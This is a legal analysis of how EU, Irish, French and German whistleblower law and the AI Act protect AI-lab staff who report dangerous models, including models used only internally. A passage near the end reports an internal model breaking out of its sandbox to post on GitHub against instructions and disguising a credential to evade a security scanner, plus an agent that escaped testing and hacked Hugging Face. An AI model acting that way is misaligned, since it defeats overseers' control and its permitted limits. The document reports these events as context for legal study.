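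Suppose the researcher reads that EU law requires consumer products to be safe, concludes that this rule covers chatbots, and reports her test results to an authority as a breach. A court later decides that product safety law does not cover a model that criminals might misuse. She should keep her protection if someone in her position could reasonably have made the same mistake.

This seems a good answer for workers who are unsure of the law, who are probably the majority, but it does not help a worker who knows that there is no rule. If the researcher writes "this release is legal, but it could get people killed", she has stated that she does not believe there is a breach. Knowing more law therefore reduces a worker's protection, and an in-house lawyer would have less than a laboratory technician with the same test results.

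An employer could take advantage of this by sending every evaluator a memo saying that no EU rule restricts the release of dangerous models. The memo would not settle the matter, because company lawyers can be wrong and the researcher might have good reasons to doubt them, but a court would want to know those reasons. It would help her to name in her report the rule she suspects the company of breaking, even if she is only fairly confident.

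Under Article 6, a court may not decide that a worker's belief was reasonable until two years after the company dismissed her. A cautious worker who cannot tell whether the Annex covers her, and therefore says nothing, will never have her belief assessed by a court, so the EESC's concern about discouragement remains.

### Lawful conduct that defeats a rule's purpose

The Directive does cover some lawful conduct. Under Article 5(1)(ii), a breach includes an act or omission that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the covered rules. A lawyer for the researcher could try to argue that product safety law exists to protect people's health, so releasing a model that endangers it defeats the law's purpose even if the release complies with every word. The article itself does not require a trick or a bad motive.

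But most of the acts listed in the Annex aim to protect health, consumers, the environment or fair markets. If any conduct that damaged those interests were a breach, the Directive would cover nearly all harmful behaviour by companies, and the Annex would serve little purpose.

The European Parliament and Council evidently meant the phrase more narrowly. The preamble says it refers to "abusive practices" as the EU's Court of Justice defines them. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a leading case on such practices, a German company had exported starch products to Switzerland, collected EU export subsidies, and brought the goods straight back. The court held that a company commits an abuse if it meets a rule's formal conditions without achieving the rule's purpose, and creates those conditions artificially to gain an advantage. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive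 2019/1937* (2024) also interprets the phrase as covering "abuse of law", and mentions corporate tax in particular.

On this reading, the provision covers evading a rule but not benefiting from the absence of one. Suppose an EU rule applies only to models trained with computing power above a certain limit, and a developer splits one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each below it. An employee who reported this would have a strong argument that the provision applies. An employee might also have a strong argument if their company was required to test for dangerous capabilities and used only questions it knew the model would refuse to answer.

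The researcher's managers disagreed with her in good faith and had no rule to evade. Her best argument would be that a rule's purpose matters even without an artificial scheme, but the preamble makes a court unlikely to agree. Article 6(1) may still protect her if she reasonably but wrongly believed that her managers were evading a rule.

### National security and classified information

Even a clear breach may be hard to report if it involves state secrets. Article 3(2) leaves national security to the member states and excludes reports about defence and security procurement unless the relevant Union acts cover them. Article 3(3) preserves the laws on classified information, legal and medical privilege, the secrecy of judges' deliberations and criminal procedure.

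Classified information is information that the law requires people to protect for security reasons. A developer's own "confidential" label does not make a test report classified. But a defence ministry that hires a developer to adapt a model could classify the results, and so could a government that asks for an assessment of how much the model would help a biological weapons programme. The Directive's immunity for people who break confidentiality does not override national secrecy law. The UK Act also does not protect disclosures that are crimes under the Official Secrets Act, so in both systems protection is weakest for some of the most dangerous findings.

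Some governments have excluded more than Article 3 allows. The European Commission found problems with the exclusions in about half of the member states. Some exclude everything related to national security or classified information, even in areas the Directive covers. A few exclude whole groups of people, such as military or intelligence staff. The Commission believes governments must balance secrecy against the enforcement of EU law.

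### Staff in Dublin, Paris and Munich

The Directive sets a minimum, and Article 2(2) allows member states to protect reports about other areas or acts. A large majority have done so, but most of their extensions only add more rules whose breach can be reported, so they do not protect reports of a danger that breaks no rule. According to the Commission, roughly half of the member states added areas of national law, such as corruption or other criminal offences, and several cover all serious breaches of national law that may harm the public interest.

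The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), the consolidated Irish statute, has a danger ground in section 5(3)(d) with the same wording as the UK's. In January 2023 Ireland added breaches of EU law as a separate ground, paragraph (h), and kept the danger ground as it was. The researcher in Dublin can therefore rely on her test results much as she could in London.

She would be better off in some ways than in London. Section 5 does not require her to believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, though it excludes purely personal grievances. If the company disputes that her disclosure is protected, the court must presume that it is unless someone proves otherwise. According to the Law Reform Commission's text, Ireland's definition of "worker" also includes people who provide services under almost any kind of contract, so it would cover the freelance tester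 whom the UK Act and the Directive might both leave out.

However, the Irish Act may not protect some evaluators. Section 5(5) excludes matters that the worker or her employer has the job of detecting or investigating, unless the employer caused or contributed to them. This should not affect a developer's own safety team, because their employer built the dangerous model. But if a developer hires a separate company to test its model, an employee of that company who finds a danger might fall outside the Act. Her employer's job is to detect such dangers, and the developer is responsible for the model, so she might be protected only if her own employer had also done something wrong, such as concealing the result. The Directive has no such exception, so an Irish court should be reluctant to apply section 5(5) to a report of a breach of EU law.

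The word "likely" in the Irish danger ground also raises the question discussed above about a 5% chance of catastrophe. *Kraus* does not bind Irish courts, but they may find it persuasive.

France uses broader language. *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) defines a whistleblower as someone who reports or discloses a crime, a breach of various kinds of law, or "une menace ou un préjudice pour l'intérêt général" (a threat or harm to the general interest). The threat does not have to break a rule. A 2016 anti-corruption law required it to be serious, as a document from the Assemblée nationale shows, but the 2022 law dropped that word.

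The French wording suits AI dangers better than the British or Irish wording. A 5% chance of mass death is a "threat" in the ordinary sense of the word, and a researcher reporting it would not need to show that harm was "likely". "The general interest" can also include harms that the UK's danger ground mostly misses, such as the theft of a model's weights by a hostile state, a day without card payments, or large-scale manipulation of voters. But the phrase is vague, so an employer and a worker can easily disagree about what it covers.

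French law also excludes national defence secrets and requires the whistleblower to act in good faith and without direct financial reward. An ordinary salary should not count as a reward for reporting, but someone might argue that it does count when a developer pays an outside tester for each dangerous flaw she finds.

Germany's whistleblower law, the *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen*, goes well beyond the Directive because it includes purely national rules on health and safety, but it still requires a breach. Section 2 covers any breach that carries a criminal penalty. It also covers a breach that carries a regulatory fine, if the rule broken protects life, limb or health, or the rights of employees and their representatives. A further list covers other breaches of particular German and EU laws.

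German criminal law is a weak substitute, because it punishes negligent killing or injury only once someone has died or been hurt. Before the release, the researcher would have to argue that her managers were very likely to commit such an offence, which she could not do with a 5% estimate.

The table applies the three laws to four hypothetical findings that an employee might want to report. A court could disagree with some of the answers.

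| Finding | Dublin | Paris | Munich |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model gives a beginner usable help with a biological weapon, and no rule forbids its release | Probably covered, as a danger to health or safety | Covered, as a threat to the general interest | Probably not covered |
| A foreign state could easily steal the model's weights | Only with a link to physical danger or a broken rule | Probably covered | Only if the weak security breaks a covered rule |
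| The model can shift voters' opinions on a large scale, lawfully | Probably not covered | Arguably covered | Not covered |
| The company unlawfully exposes users' personal data | Covered | Covered | Covered |

An employee who moves from Dublin to Munich within the same company could therefore lose protection for reporting the same danger. In Munich, she should look for a German or EU rule that the company may have broken before she reports, and take advice on whether her belief in the breach is reasonable. In Dublin or Paris, she can concentrate on describing the danger, but it would still be sensible to mention any EU rule she reasonably suspects the company of breaking. The wider Irish and French grounds exist only in national law, and the Directive protects reports to EU bodies only when they concern breaches within its scope.

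### Faulty national laws and the review of the Directive

The Directive works through national law, so a badly drafted statute can leave a worker with less protection than the Directive requires. National courts must interpret their law in line with a directive as far as they can. But under long-standing case law of the Court of Justice, a worker cannot enforce a directive directly against a private employer if the national statute plainly conflicts with it. Nearly all AI developers are private companies, so this limit matters for their workers.

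In its July 2024 report, the European Commission found many faults of this kind. Only three member states had notified complete laws by the 2021 deadline. Several states' laws omitted the "object or purpose" part of the definition of a breach. Several did not cover reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur or attempts to conceal a breach, and any of these gaps could leave a researcher who reports before a release unprotected. A few seemed to make protection depend on the worker's motives. Several also failed to cover Union acts that the EU later added to the Annex, which suggests that newer subjects such as AI may be left out too.

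The Commission has acted against governments that were late to pass whistleblower laws, and the Court of Justice has imposed fines. The Commission has been much slower to address the content of those laws. The Whistleblowing International Network's *EU Whistleblowing Monitor* (2026) reported in April that none of the 27 member states yet complied fully and that there had been no enforcement action over the laws' content. The network is a campaigning organisation, but the Commission's own findings support much of its assessment.

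Article 27(3) required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive had worked and whether the EU should extend it, but the Commission was still consulting then. It planned to finish its evaluation by the last quarter of 2026, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *EU Evaluation of Whistleblowing Directive Now Underway*. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) reports that a public questionnaire ran from 28 January to 22 April 2026. On 27 November, experts from the member states met in Brussels with the preliminary findings of a supporting study on their agenda, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). The Commission does not appear to have published a final evaluation or proposed a wider scope since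 then.

Not all campaigners support revising the Directive. Nowers and Terracol refer in their subtitle to the "Ugly Risk of Revision", presumably because governments that reopened the Directive could weaken it as well as strengthen it. That risk is real, but staff who find dangers that break no rule have little protection to lose under the present text.

The extension that Article 27(3) names, to workers' health and safety and working conditions, would not help them much either. If the EU only added its existing laws on those subjects to the Annex, an engineer could report unlawful working hours or an unsafe laboratory, but the researcher, who is concerned about the public, would still need a breach of Union law to report. To cover her, the EU would have to make danger itself a ground for reporting, as Ireland has done, or keep writing AI rules that she could report her employer for breaking.

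## The AI Act's addition to the Directive's coverage

The AI Act is the main set of rules whose breach the researcher could report. Its Article 87, a single sentence, applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, a law firm's copy of the provision, presents it with recital 172, which gives the reason that Union law should protect people who blow the whistle on infringements of the Act. The Directive supplies the rest, including the rules on who qualifies for protection and the test of reasonable belief.

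Article 87 of the AI Act refers to "infringements", while the Directive refers to "breaches", which include lawful conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. An employer could argue that "infringements" is narrower and would not cover such conduct. That argument seems weak because Article 87 applies the whole Directive, including its definitions, but the provision is too new for courts to have settled much about it.

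### Why protection began on 2 August 2026

Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date. Article 113 sets the Act's start dates, mostly by chapter, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the general date and a list of exceptions. The first prohibitions started in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Chapter IX, which contains Article 87, is not among the exceptions.

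For a year, therefore, developers had duties under the AI Act, but the Directive did not protect staff who reported breaches of them. The European Commission admitted this when the AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission warned that workers who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting had no legal protection against retaliation by their employer. A worker in London was better protected during that year, because the UK Act's legal-duty ground covers a foreign obligation as soon as it binds the employer.

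In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, so Article 87 is unchanged. It also keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date. The whistleblower protection in Article 87 therefore began on time, although many of the duties that whistleblowers might have reported on were postponed.

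The EU did not add the AI Act to the Directive's Annex. Articles 102 to 110 of the AI Act amend nine other EU laws, but not the Whistleblower Directive. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the annex of a different directive, on collective lawsuits by consumer groups, so the drafters knew how to make such a change. At EU level the omission probably makes no difference, because a later regulation can extend an earlier directive without amending its annex. It could matter in countries whose whistleblower statutes copy the Annex or refer to it.

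### Where national law does not mention the AI Act

How much a national parliament has to change its whistleblower statute depends on the original wording. The French definition of a whistleblower includes people who report any violation of EU law, so France had no list to update. Ireland's ground for reporting breaches of EU law refers to the acts in the Directive's Annex, so the AI Act does not obviously fall within it. But another Irish ground covers failures to comply with any legal obligations except those in the worker's own contract, and the AI Act binds companies in Ireland directly.

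It is harder to establish whether German law covers breaches of the AI Act. The list in section 2 of Germany's whistleblower law includes directly applicable EU legislation on product safety and conformity. A worker could argue that this includes the AI Act, though the argument is stronger for the Act's rules on finished AI systems than for its duties on general-purpose models. She could also rely on the provision covering breaches that carry a fine, if the rule breached protects life or health. Her employer would reply that this provision refers to fines under German law, whereas the Commission fines model providers under EU law.

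Workers face the greatest risk in countries whose laws use a closed list and offer no broader ground for protection. A guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu warned before August 2026 that some member states might be slow to cover the AI Act. The warning was reasonable because the Commission had already found that several states had not kept up with earlier additions to the Annex. A worker in such a country should check the current statute before reporting.

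If the national statute doesn't mention the AI Act, the whistleblower's most interesting argument is that Article 87 still gives her the Directive's protection against her employer, because it is part of a regulation. An EU regulation binds private companies without national legislation, whereas a directive normally does not. The employer would answer that Article 87 only extends the Directive, which still needs national law to give it effect.

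Her argument seems fairly strong where national law already forbids retaliation but leaves the AI Act off its list, because the court only has to treat the Act as if it were listed. It is much weaker where national law has no remedy. She can also rely on the national courts' duty to interpret their law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and on the test of reasonable belief. Anyone who has read Article 87 has very good grounds to believe that a breach of the AI Act is within the Directive's scope.

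If all this fails, she may be able to sue the state. Since *Francovich* (1991), in which Italian workers lost wages because Italy had not implemented a directive, the Court of Justice has held that a government can owe damages to people harmed by its failure to implement EU law. The failure must be sufficiently serious, and the case could take years, so few workers would rely on this remedy when deciding whether to report a danger.

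### The argument that product safety law already covered the AI Act

Workers who reported AI Act breaches before 2 August 2026 had protection from the start if the Directive's product safety rules already covered those breaches.

One version of the argument is that the AI Act is itself product safety law. Much of the Act's design comes from that field, including conformity assessments, CE marks and market surveillance authorities. Under Article 79(1), an AI system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights is a "product presenting a risk", a term from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Directive covers breaches of "safety and compliance requirements for products placed in the Union market".

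The Directive's Annex, as adopted in 2019, covers product safety requirements only as defined by the general product safety rules, the rules on motor vehicles, and the laws on manufactured products listed in Annexes I and II to the market surveillance regulation. The AI Act did not amend either of those annexes to include itself. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products from later in 2024, did amend Annex I in this way. The Directive's list is exhaustive, so the AI Act is not covered merely because it resembles the laws on it.

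The argument is even weaker for frontier models, because Article 79 covers AI systems, such as chatbots, and not the general-purpose models inside them. Those models have their own chapter in the Act, which only the Commission can enforce. Article 87 would also have been unnecessary if the Directive had already covered all AI Act breaches, although legislatures sometimes repeat themselves for clarity.

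The Commission likewise said protection would "only extend" to reports of AI Act infringements from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

A more modest version of the argument is sound, because conduct that breaches the AI Act can also breach an older law that the Directive covers. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* explains that some AI-related activities concerning product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security might have been covered before August 2026. Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, made a similar point about product safety, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. An engineer who reported in 2025 that a talking toy gave children dangerous advice could probably have relied on the EU's toy safety rules. Such rules would not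 have helped the researcher, because the researcher's model endangers people who have never bought it.

Some disputes will involve a report made before 2 August 2026 and retaliation after it. Suppose a worker reported an AI Act breach in May 2026 and her employer dismissed her for it that October. The Act has no transitional rule for this case. EU courts normally apply a new rule to the future effects of an existing situation, so she can argue that Article 87 covers retaliation that happened after it took effect. Her employer would argue that she had no protected status when she made the report. She would probably have been safer if she had reported the breach again after 2 August, while she still had her job.

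### Duties that make a danger reportable

The duties most useful to a whistleblower bind the "provider" of a general-purpose model, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models broadly, with some exemptions for open-source models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under Article 55 if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.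 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can try to show that a model above it does not.

The table gives one report that an insider could make about each duty. The examples are invented.

| Duty | What an insider could report |
| --- | --- |
| Article 52: notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for high-impact capabilities | A training run passed 10^25 operations in March, and by June the company had told nobody |
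| Article 53: keep up-to-date technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the AI Office | The documentation leaves out the tests in which the model gave beginners usable help with a biological weapon |
| Article 55(1)(a): evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | The company tested an early version, retrained the model on biology papers, and released it without testing it again |
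| Article 55(1)(b): assess and mitigate systemic risks | Managers released the model without the filter that their own risk assessment had said it needed |
| Article 55(1)(c): document serious incidents and report them without undue delay | A customer used the model to attack a hospital's computers, a patient died, and the company decided not to tell the AI Office |
| Article 55(1)(d): protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity | Dozens of contractors can copy the model's weights without approval, and the company has put off fixing this until after the launch |
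| Article 5: do not use manipulation or exploit vulnerable people in ways likely to cause significant harm | A companion chatbot tells lonely teenagers that their friends dislike them, and the company's own data link this to self-harm |

Article 53 is probably the easiest to use, because a worker can prove an omission by comparing two documents. But it is a documentation duty, so a company that records an alarming result in full and then releases the model anyway has complied with it.

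The duty to mitigate systemic risk in Article 55(1)(b) matters most to the researcher. Her case assumed that no statute forbade the release, but this duty comes close to forbidding it if the model has systemic risk and is on sale in the EU. The AI Act defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, so a 5% chance of a mass-casualty attack plainly counts as a risk.

However, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had failed to assess or mitigate the risk, and the article does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk. If new safeguards cut the chance of an attack from 5% to 1%, the company has mitigated the risk, but a 1% chance of mass death is still terrible. The researcher could say that the mitigation was inadequate, and the managers could say that they had done what competent developers do. She would not have to win that argument to keep her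 protection, because the test is reasonable belief, and this is considerably better than having no rule.

Article 55 therefore closes much, but not all, of the gap between the two laws. A worker has no breach to report if she thinks that her employer has met every duty in the AI Act but that the model is still too dangerous to sell. In Ireland or France she could rely on the wider national grounds, but probably not in Germany.

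The definitions leave out some dangers. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. A model trained only to design proteins could greatly help someone make a toxin, but it is probably not a general-purpose model, so neither Article 53 nor Article 55 would apply. A "serious incident" must have led to actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the police arrest a customer the day before an attack that the model helped him plan, the company probably has no incident to report under Article 55(1)(c). An insider would have to argue instead that the near miss showed that the company had failed to mitigate the risk.

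Under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d), inadequate security is itself a breach. One of the clearest gaps in the UK Act's danger ground is that it covers weak security only if the worker can link it to people getting hurt. It is harder to determine whether any of these duties binds a developer that keeps a model for its own use.

The Article 5 prohibitions mostly concern abusive products and practices, and none mentions weapons or loss of control. Staff at frontier developers could still come across breaches. The European Commission has noted that developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) may need to build in safeguards to avoid prohibited manipulation. The Digital Omnibus also added bans on systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These bans can apply even if the developer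 did not intend that use, provided such images are a foreseeable result and the safeguards are inadequate. An engineer could report, for example, that users can get past an image generator's filter by misspelling a word.

### Duties that have not started yet

The AI Act's duties start on different dates, and the Digital Omnibus moved several of them.

| Start date | What applies from then |
| --- | --- |
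| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, except those already on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 87, and the Commission's powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual images |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
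| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |

A developer that ignored Article 55 in January 2026 was breaking the law, even though the Commission could not yet fine it. A worker who now reports that breach is protected, because the Directive covers breaches that have already occurred.

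Because older models have a later deadline, a worker needs to know when her employer first released the model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, missed the extra two years by less than a week. If a developer updates a model every few months, it may be unclear whether the current version counts as old or new. A worker who is unsure can say so in her report and explain why she thinks the duties apply.

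The high-risk duties start later because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. If a frontier developer sells a tool for screening job applicants and an engineer finds that nobody has checked whether it works, this failure to check does not breach the high-risk rules before December 2027. Data protection or equality law might still help the engineer, but under the AI Act she can only predict that the company will break the rules once they begin.

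The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur" and sets no limit on how far ahead they may be. If the engineer reports in November 2027 that her managers have decided to ignore the rules due the next month, she has a good case. The same report a year earlier would be much weaker, because the company would have plenty of time to change its mind or withdraw the product. Her best evidence would be a written decision not to comply, or a design flaw too deep to fix before the deadline.

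She might also still be protected if she was wrong about the date. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them only days before, and the same European Commission page on AI agents gave the original date. A worker who relied on a page like that would have had very good grounds for her mistake. Her grounds would be weaker if her employer had sent all its staff a note about the new timetable.

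The rules for high-risk systems already on the market create a further difficulty. If a developer lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties. A worker who sees her employer rushing out an untested system to beat the deadline has no breach to report on that basis, because the EU chose to allow it. But if the only early sale was a sham, perhaps to another company in the same group, she could argue that it was the kind of artificial arrangement the Court of Justice condemned in *Emsland-Stärke*.

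### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes general terms in Article 55, such as "adequate" and "state of the art", more specific. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process run by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

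The Code's detail can be very useful to a whistleblower. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a company's lawyers could dispute what that means. The Code gives its signatories two days to send a first report if a model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it may have caused a death. An employee who knows that a signatory has left such a death unreported for a month can say fairly confidently that the report is late.

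The safety and security chapter also asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". In its examples of such a culture, staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, and the company tells them about its whistleblower policy every year. The company also does not retaliate against a worker who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if she has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

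That last example does not require a breach of any law. It would cover the researcher in Munich even if she wrote that the release was legal, which makes it closer to the UK Act's danger ground than to the Directive. But it is only an example, and a signatory can point to other signs of a healthy culture instead. The final text is weaker than a March 2025 draft, which made non-retaliation a separate commitment. A dismissed worker probably could not sue to enforce the Code, because it is a set of promises about how the company will comply with the AI Act, not a contract with its staff.

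By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's staff have the same rights under Article 87 as staff at other companies, but they cannot hold Meta to the commitments that the signatories made.

Departing from the Code is not itself a breach of the AI Act. Article 55(2) lets signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply and requires other companies to do so by "alternative adequate means". The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the AI Act to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company has met its duties.

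A departure from the Code can still be good evidence of a breach. A signatory that skips a test the Code calls for, and does nothing equivalent, has probably failed to evaluate the model properly, which breaches Article 55. But it has done nothing wrong if it ran a better test instead. A worker should therefore name the Article 55 duty she thinks the company has breached, and cite the Code to show what competent developers do. If her report mentions only the Code, the employer can more easily say that she was complaining about a voluntary scheme.

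If a signatory of the Code dismisses an employee for reporting a systemic risk, she would still have to bring her claim under national whistleblower law. But breaking its commitment not to retaliate could increase any fine the company receives for breaching the AI Act, because the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

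## A dangerous model used only inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves long before they sell it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before its release. He also cites an early 2026 estimate by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Before release, any danger from a model arises inside the company.

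OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a case of this kind. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In one internal evaluation, it looked for ways to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, which is the subject of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked entrants to submit their results on the public website GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to block its access to the outside) and then posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

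In another incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on such incidents, and added a monitor that can halt a session. It then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

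OpenAI paused the model and reports no injuries. Suppose instead that an engineer saw both incidents while staff were still using the model, her managers refused to pause it, and she wanted to tell a public authority. The real incidents happened before Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, so assume that the ones she saw happened that autumn.

### When an unreleased model counts as on the market

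Under the Directive, the engineer's disclosure must concern a breach of Union law. The best candidate is a failure to assess or mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 of the AI Act. But according to recital 97 of the Act, the duties for general-purpose models apply once the provider places the model on the market. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

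On the most natural reading, a model that only staff can use has not been placed on the market. Article 2(1)(a) supports this reading because it applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

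Pistillo's best argument for covering internal use depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model can do little for a company's staff until engineers connect it to software, computing power and tools, and the Act calls that combination an AI system. A company that gives such a system to its staff in the EU has arguably put it into service. Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. Article 55 would then apply to the model, even if no customer had used it. OpenAI's model could run experiments and post to Slack, so it was clearly part of such a system.

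The employer's best answer is in the same recital, which says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal work that is not essential to any product or service it offers others, provided that this does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its chatbot would work without an experimental model that solves mathematical problems. This would be harder to argue if staff relied on the model to write the chatbot's code or test its safety. The employer must also show that the use does not affect anyone's rights, which would be difficult if the model had accessed files containing personal data.

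The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give the engineer some support. Pistillo notes that the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include a model "used for internal processes". The example would contradict recital 97 if it covered every internal use, so it presumably covers only uses that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. Pistillo also considers a broader reading, in which any use in the provider's own business counts as use on the market, but he doubts it because it would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

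The engineer's argument is also much weaker if only people in San Francisco can use the model, because the definition of putting into service refers to the company's own use "in the Union". Other parts of Article 2(1) may bring the company within the Act, since they cover people in the EU who use an AI system and foreign companies whose systems produce output that is used in the EU. But these parts concern systems rather than models. The Act's duties on users of AI systems mostly concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, so they would not give her an Article 55 breach to report.

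### The exclusions for research and testing

Even if internal use can count, the employer could rely on two exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Research may not be this model's sole purpose. It disproved a conjecture, but OpenAI describes it as general-purpose, and a faster way to train language models has obvious commercial uses.

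Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research without defining either. Pistillo suggests borrowing from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can include scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not one that helps the company use its chips more efficiently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly concludes that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify.

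The employer could object that the analogy with chemicals is loose. Scientific research can be enormous in scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Even so, Article 2(6) seems a weak defence for a general-purpose model that staff use for many tasks, because it requires research to be the model's "sole" purpose.

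Article 2(8) is more useful to the employer. It excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. The GitHub post happened during an internal evaluation, which sounds like testing. The engineer could answer that the model was already in use, since OpenAI calls the arrangement "internal deployment" and says this use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. However, the company could reply that limited, monitored use was itself a form of testing.

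Article 2(8) does not exclude tests under real-world conditions, as the German news report *Hugging-Face-Hack* from Hardwareluxx points out. That exception mainly covers planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits poorly when a model unexpectedly escapes from a sandbox.

### Duties before release and the dispute over testing

The engineer is in a better position if the company intends to sell the model in the EU later. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the European Commission says providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 52 also suggests that the Act can apply before release, because the two-week notification deadline runs from when the model meets the capability test. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company should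 continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

But Pistillo separates the duties that apply before a covered model is released from the question of whether the Act covers a model that the company never releases. If the company plans to release the model in March, the engineer can report in November that it is neglecting risks it must assess throughout the model's life, or that it is very likely to be in breach when it releases the model. If the company plans to keep the model for itself, she has to rely on the argument about internal systems.

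Lawyers argued in 2026 about whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models, after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The lawyer Barry Scannell said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act, but warns that future ones may not be.

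Under the official's test, the GitHub post would be a weak case. People in the EU could see it, but it mainly gave contestants a better method. The official's position also seems narrower than the Commission's statement that the duties start with pre-training, although a regulator can believe a duty exists and choose not to enforce it.

Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that arise solely from internal deployment, and that still seems right. The engineer probably has the better argument if staff across the EU use the model every day to build products, while the employer probably does if a few researchers are trying it out under supervision.

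### An engineer who guesses wrong

Suppose the engineer reports a breach of Article 55, the company dismisses her, and a court later decides that the AI Act does not cover internal use. She can still be protected under the Directive's reasonable-grounds test, despite her mistake. The legal uncertainty helps her, because an employer would struggle to show that she was unreasonable to believe the Commission's own statement about when the duties begin.

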